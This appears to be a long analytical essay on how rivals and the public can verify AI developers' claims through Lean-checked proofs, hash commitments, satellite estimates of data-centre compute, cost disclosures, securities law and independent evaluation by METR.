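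A proof assistant is a program that does this checking mechanically. In Lean, the one AI developers mostly use, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the argument in a formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author has to define an even number as twice a whole number, write the two numbers as 2a and 2b, and justify the step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b). If the author marks a gap in the proof, Lean records that the proof depends on an unproved step.

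The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. If somebody defined "even" so loosely that 3 counted, Lean would accept proofs about the wrong thing. Checking this is far less work than reading the argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* pointed out that, for ten results OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, a reader had twelve formal statements to compare with the claims instead of 249 pages to read.

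AI has also made it easier to write proofs in Lean. FrenzyMath's mathematicians and AI agents translated most of the proof of Perelman's theorem into Lean within half a month. Some steps that any expert would accept at a glance are still hard to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes one, a statement that a simple calculation runs quickly, as "painfully obviously true" but very complicated to formalise. The lack of a Lean proof is therefore only weak evidence against a result. But no amount of publicity would let a developer without the ability produce a Lean proof of a famous open problem.

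### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic released a separate one. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables, each true or false, can be set to meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number c above 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

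OpenAI's method replaces c with a quantity that shrinks as the puzzle grows. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent as n times (log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant factor. With logarithms to base 2, that fraction is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. The fraction eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. By 28 October two outside researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs.

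The refutation is evidence of how well the models can discover proofs, but it doesn't make any real puzzle easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A foreign ministry would have been badly mistaken to take the news to mean that American companies could now solve such puzzles quickly, and perhaps break codes that way.

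OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers dated 4 December, came from an unnamed internal model. The conjecture was that every space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous reverse turns one into the other, and smoothly the same if some such map and its reverse are both smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth, but whose reverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero because its graph becomes vertical there.

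One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the proof has to rule out every possible smooth equivalence between the counterexample and the ordinary sphere. It uses an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. Lean accepted the disproof using only its standard axioms and with no steps left unproved. OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many such counterexamples, but the theorem Lean checked doesn't cover that result, so mathematicians have to read the papers to judge it.

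Anyone can repeat the check on the disproof. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) describes how the website Go Check Yourself began on 5 December by saving an exact copy of OpenAI's files and comparing the formal statement with the conjecture. The site planned to rebuild the whole proof next. OpenAI can't influence that work, and the site needs no access to the model. A rival government thus gets good evidence about a system that it can't test and that OpenAI may never release.

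### What a proof leaves open

Lean doesn't record who or what wrote a proof, so in principle a company could hide a mathematician behind its model, as Tesla used remote operators. In 1957, CIA analysts asked whether faking such evidence would have been harder than having the real thing. For a single proof, it might not be. But in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and hiding enough mathematicians to do that would have been far harder than building the model.

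People may still have contributed part of a result. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that one of OpenAI's two Poincaré proofs uses "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined in earlier papers. The Lean proof takes the other proof's route. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work, so this takes little away from the achievement, but a rival wondering whether AI can open up a new field by itself should notice how much of the groundwork already existed.

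Human help during the work is harder to see. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, whose rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported attempts at all ten, but the company's models had received feedback from experts while working on them. In May, OpenAI's model solved a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians said people had needed to clean up its argument to make it convincing, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

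A proof can also be correct but not new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős problems, showed that the model had found solutions that were already published, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts. Lean would not have caught this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

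In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed, and a dispute followed over the proof's origins. The Next Web noted that OpenAI told reporters on a call before publishing the proof, while Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related problems, had published proofs that anyone could check by machine. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning what method they were using, which OpenAI denied. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the idea came from. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University urged mathematicians to demand documentation of which agents, training data and prompts OpenAI used, and when.

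The number of failures matters too. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given for the October release, so if the 372 were all it solved, it must have attempted more than 3,700. A low success rate does little harm in mathematics, because answers are easy to check and the developer can discard the failures. A commander who asks a model where an enemy will attack can't discard the wrong answers, because nobody knows yet which ones are wrong.

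The cost of a result also depends on how many attempts failed. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems it solved in the summer, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. If it solved one in ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for Anthropic's search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found a 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but the search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total. It also found several dozen other flaws. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on their own) 88 hours, which is roughly a century of work for one agent. A rival that wants to know how many such results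 a company can produce each year needs these totals.

It is also uncertain how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. When a program can check each answer immediately, a developer can train a model on millions of attempts and let it try again whenever it fails. Programs can check proofs and some kinds of software bug this way, but not most military and political judgements. The reason to expect wider ability is that developers increasingly use general methods. Wei said that OpenAI's Olympiad model came from new general training techniques rather than methods specific to mathematics. If so, progress in proofs should come with progress in other fields, but a rival has to test those fields directly, since the proofs would look the same either way.

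### Hash commitments

A developer may have good reason to delay publishing a finding. Details of an unrepaired software flaw, for example, would help attackers. The developer can instead publish a hash of a document describing the finding, which will let it prove later that it already had the finding. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a document. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the document or to make a second document with the same hash. When the developer releases the document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one published earlier. If they match, the document existed when the developer published the hash.

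When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of several findings. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes (Anthropic 2026).

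The date on a hash is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. A cautious outsider would date a hash by the oldest copy of the ledger that contains it and that someone else saved.

An unopened hash is also cheap talk, because it could be the hash of a blank page. The same is true when a company hashes its cryptographic findings and never reveals them. One opened hash isn't enough either if the sender can choose which to open. Someone could appear to have predicted ten yes-or-no events by publishing a hash of each of the 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes and later revealing only the right one. Anthropic's ledger makes this kind of selection easier to spot, because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date and is marked as withdrawn by the company.

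If a finding is short enough to guess, a rival can hash every likely sentence until one matches, so a careful sender adds random characters to the document before hashing it. A hash doesn't show whether a person or a model made the finding, or whether the finding is correct. To judge either, readers need the document itself or someone who has examined it. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws on Anthropic's list and confirmed 94% of them.

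Hashes could also help settle disputes over who proved a theorem first. According to Voss, the core discovery behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis dates from 16 October, ten days before the announcements. A hash posted that day would let anyone confirm this. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, hashes of each side's drafts could show what each had written by a given date, but not whether one side had heard about the other's method.

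## Chips, data centres and spending

Unlike a published proof, which is evidence of what a model has done, chips and data centres are evidence of the computing resources a developer has. A rival can often see these resources long before the developer has trained anything on them.

Money spent on a data centre is a sunk cost, and the chips cost a weak developer as much as a strong one. Buying them therefore shows that a developer has money and gives AI a high priority, but not that its researchers are good. Suppose 90% of leading developers and 30% of mediocre ones have more than 100,000 advanced chips. Having that many chips is then evidence of a leading developer, with a likelihood ratio of only 3. Lacking them is stronger evidence of a mediocre one, with a ratio of 7, because few developers can train a leading model without them.

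Announced future spending is weaker evidence because the developer can still cancel it. Satellite images collected by Epoch AI show that Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

### Estimating computing power from outside

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but has cooling equipment on or around it, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

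To estimate how many chips a data centre holds, analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat units of that size can remove. They then subtract an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting, to get the power available to the computers, and divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server.

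At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects about 80% of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. Counting buildings would have led to an overestimate of the site's AI computing capacity. The other zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts.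 In some images the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning, and vapour hung over at least one tower. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch AI assumed in *Huawei Horinger* that server racks were about 76% full, the reported rate for the area, which left 170 megawatts for the three buildings. It inferred the type of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. These assumptions gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. According to Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit. The site therefore had the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

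The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between 3% and 12% of its capacity. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether Horinger is a little larger than another Chinese site, but Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 at any value in that range.

The weakest part of the estimate is probably the sales data. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the revenue in the company's accounts by estimated chip prices. Nvidia is a listed company, so false accounts would expose it to lawsuits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also disclosed sales totals. Up to October 2025, Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, while Huang said 4 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, the method gave 2.54 million, while Huang said 3 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts'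 estimates and has no disclosed total to check them against.

A government could try to look strong by building an empty data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. At that rate, a shell the size of Horinger's operating buildings would still cost about $2 billion, compared with $6.4 billion for an equipped one. A thermal camera might also reveal that the shell was empty.

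Hiding capacity looks easier. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips. Many small sites could also add up to a large total unnoticed. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Comparing the largest known site in each country therefore doesn't measure the gap in their total capacity. Two other Chinese sites may already match Horinger, the largest known one in China.

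Unlike test scores, data centres give a rival advance notice. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. Only one new building was under construction in August 2026, so Epoch AI projects that the site will reach just 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek impressed rivals by spending little, whereas developers usually do so by spending a lot. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million hours of chip time. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

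The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its $5.576 million training cost covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries. It assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which is notional because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. At the $25,000 to $35,000 that Epoch AI estimates for an H800, buying the 2,048 chips used in the run would have cost between $51 million and $72 million.

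Many people nevertheless took it as the price of building a leading model. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that commentators in both countries saw DeepSeek's efficiency as evidence that export controls had failed, and that a strong AI industry didn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Allen found some merit in the first claim but rejected the second.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million headline figure to quoting the cost of one part of a product as the cost of the whole. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds, and that the two companies' servers had cost about $1.6 billion. They were confident that hardware spending was well over $500 million. Some of their evidence was public, such as job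 advertisements offering access to tens of thousands of chips, but the totals depended on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, which outsiders can't fully check.

According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei of Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek had built its model for a good deal less than American companies had spent on similar ones. But he said the savings were far smaller than people had suggested and in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had reason to play down the achievement. His concession therefore deserves more weight than his criticism.

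Others suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the final run. Epoch AI checked this by estimating how much computation the run needed. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The chips could have done more than four times as many in the hours DeepSeek reported, so the reported time was more than enough. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting, and thought the run looked expensive for a model of that design.

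Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the published weights, but the number of training tokens comes from DeepSeek alone. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, the true cost could have been twice as high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a rough check. A standard rule for how much text a model needs suggested 13.4 trillion tokens, and the paper's formulas predicted 2.5 million chip hours, both close to DeepSeek's figures.

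In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, in which the company said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia A100 chips, which it had used to prepare experiments with a smaller model, CTV News reported. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted them.

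| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Turning V3 into R1 | DeepSeek |
| $5.6 million | Chip time for V3's final training run, at $2 an hour | DeepSeek |
| $51 million to $72 million | Buying the 2,048 chips used in that run | Calculated from Epoch AI's prices |
| Well over $500 million | Hardware over the company's history | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers, including those shared with High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues |

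The published figure for the final run has held up, but the cost of the whole effort is still an outside estimate. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek obtained chips in violation of the export controls. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls began. Nvidia, which does not want the controls tightened, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

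### Huawei chips and live traffic

In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode reported that DeepSeek had also published the code it uses to serve models on those chips.

Several parties gain if people believe this. Huawei would sell more chips. Beijing could argue that American export controls are futile, and DeepSeek would please a government that wants a home-grown industry. In April, the government of Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, had already carried an article called *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia reliance* (2026). Nvidia, which argues that the controls help Huawei, could also cite the claim. A developer with smuggled Nvidia chips would have a reason to say it had used Huawei's.

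DeepSeek's earlier statements make the claim more believable. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had warned in April that V4 would have trouble serving enough users until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's new chips. A company has little to gain from telling customers that its model will be slow. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek also expected to cut the price of V4 Pro as Huawei increased production. A price cut would fit the claim, but DeepSeek could also lower prices by accepting less profit.

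Anyone with Ascend 950 chips can run the published code and measure its speed. That would show that the chips can do the work, but not how much of DeepSeek's traffic they handle. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. An auditor could find out by comparing DeepSeek's server logs with its electricity use and chip purchases. Outsiders would have to rely on estimates of Huawei's output, which is small. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need at 73 times Huawei's usable supply in 2026.

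Even if confirmed, the claim would apply only to running a finished model. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips working together for weeks, and the South China Morning Post wrote in April that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. Quartz (2026) reported that outsiders did not know how much of V4's training had used Huawei hardware. Hugging Face examined the documentation of 4,000 popular models and found that Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory to disclose training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

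A Huawei-led team later said it had post-trained a DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training refines a model after the main training run and took 0.2% of V3's chip time, though newer models need much more of it. The result is therefore some evidence that Huawei's chips can train models, but not that they could have handled V4's main run.

Leaked remarks can be better evidence than public ones, because the speaker wasn't trying to impress outsiders. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, compares Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's. The transcript is detailed enough for engineers to test his claims against public data. But readers also have to consider who leaked it and whether Liang expected his remarks to stay private.

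Huawei's chips are not always made in China. SemiAnalysis reported that the American government and others had taken apart Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs and found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in every one. Huawei had got round sanctions by buying about $500 million worth through another company, Sophgo. Only a similar examination of the 950 could show how self-sufficient Huawei has become.

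### Why inputs don't settle results

Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips and was no stronger. A rival that judged the two models by computing power would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three-quarters each year. At that rate, the 14-fold difference between Colossus 2 and Horinger equals about 1.9 years of progress in methods. A Chinese developer could make up for it only by staying that far ahead in methods, which would be hard to sustain if it published them. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately.

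Counts of a country's own chips can also miss computing that its developers rent in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore distinguishes the computing a company uses from the computing it owns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how Chinese companies use computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. Legal imports can also change the total quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

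Distillation further weakens the link between chips and capability, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to repeat all the work behind them. It may then have too few chips to explain how good its model is. A rival that sees this mismatch can't tell from the chips alone whether the developer found a better method, had hidden hardware or copied someone else.

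## Company statements about models that outsiders cannot test

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer has, but if the developer keeps a model in-house, they learn about the model mainly from the developer. The developer may describe abilities it won't demonstrate or dangers that it says rule out a release.

### Warning or advertisement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could then confirm that GPT-2 wrote fluently but often drifted off topic. OpenAI was right that the model was an advance but probably overrated the danger.

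At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

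A company that found something alarming in its model might warn that the model is too dangerous to sell. A sceptic would call the warning advertising, because it makes the model sound worth paying for. It could also give a company with too few chips to serve customers an excuse not to sell. Suppose 80% of developers with a dangerous model would issue a warning, and 40% of developers without one would too. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

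Warning that a model is dangerous can invite regulation and lawsuits. These risks fall mainly on developers whose models really are dangerous, because nobody can sue over harm that a weak model couldn't do. They may therefore deter honest warnings more than false ones.

Claims are more useful when they include details that someone can check later. Outside firms could review many of the software flaws that Anthropic reported, but its claims about how much its models help its own staff have been harder to assess. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question a staff survey had posed and how long people had spent answering it. It urged Anthropic to state its own view in precisely defined terms, even if it had to withhold some of the evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised similar objections to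 a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

### What the law adds

The law can make it costly to lie in statements that would otherwise be cheap talk. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if the S-1 misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, though it can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for other reasons. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. If exposure of a false claim pushed the price 10% below what buyers had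 paid, they could seek about $8 billion.

Investors can also sue over a false claim in an interview or at a product launch, but they have to prove that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Regulators have punished some companies for "AI washing", or making false or unsupported claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a $225,000 penalty against the investment adviser Delphia. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such system. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that DoNotPay would pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

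Neither regulator had to measure an AI system's ability, because Delphia's system didn't exist and DoNotPay had no tests to support its claim. Proving that a company had exaggerated the ability of a real, powerful model would be much harder. Penalties of this size would also be too small to matter to OpenAI or Anthropic, for which investor lawsuits are a more serious threat.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC seems more interested in whether the companies overstated their products' safety than in whether they overstated their capability.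 A subpoena lets investigators compare public statements with internal records, so any false statement is more likely to come to light, but a foreign government will learn only what the FTC or a court publishes.

### The wording of Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

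The law offers less assurance about a company's claim when the claim is worded as an opinion or expectation. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company is liable if it didn't really hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for it that make the statement misleading. A 1995 law shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings, so companies going public have a strong reason to phrase such statements as expectations.

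A reader of the S-1 can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's managers expected the speed-up, but has no guarantee that it will happen. If it doesn't, investors will have little to sue over. The law would also do little if Anthropic had understated a speed-up that had already begun, because people who bought shares would have lost nothing unless the hidden progress caused trouble that later hurt the share price.

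The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left readers with the impression that the factor was clearly below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the amended S-1, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had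 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR could contradict Anthropic because its staff had seen the company's records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor received access to the models. A rival who trusts METR therefore has good evidence of what Anthropic's records contained, but weaker evidence that they were accurate.

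The assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation it offered was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper.

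METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate was for well-specified tasks.

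METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

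The agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know that information is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is better than not being told. But they can't repeat the reasoning, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

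How much to trust METR's judgement depends partly on its independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

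Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. He also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR criticised Anthropic's reports in May and again in November, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. The November criticism is weaker evidence of independence than the one in May, because news of faster progress two weeks before a share sale may have pleased investors as much as it worried regulators.

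Anthropic had widened METR's access in October, before METR finished the assessment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions. According to the article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A foreign ministry has most reason to care about repeatable tests, since it would probably want someone other than an American nonprofit to run them.

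### The training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining may set it back by less than six weeks in a close race, which would make the delay a less costly signal than it looks that the company is worried about what its models can do. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and some of it may make the delayed run more productive. Outsiders also don't know when pretraining would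 otherwise have begun. A company whose chips or data wouldn't be ready until January could announce the same delay without losing any time.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This costs the company sales, and anyone can see whether it keeps its word. But a company with no strong new model to sell would lose no sales by pausing, so observers need another reason to believe the model exists. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into capabilities. The public can't see whether it does, but METR's staff could check, since they already had the dates on which models became available to most employees.

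### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos 5 model. By the night of 12 June, no one outside the company had access to either model.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of 11 June with a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic said that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. When Anthropic didn't comply, the government put the models under export controls by letter.

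The letter told Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic went further and cut off every customer to make sure it complied. Fortune (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei before the letter to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, but Anthropic said officials had not identified specific concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*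 (2026).

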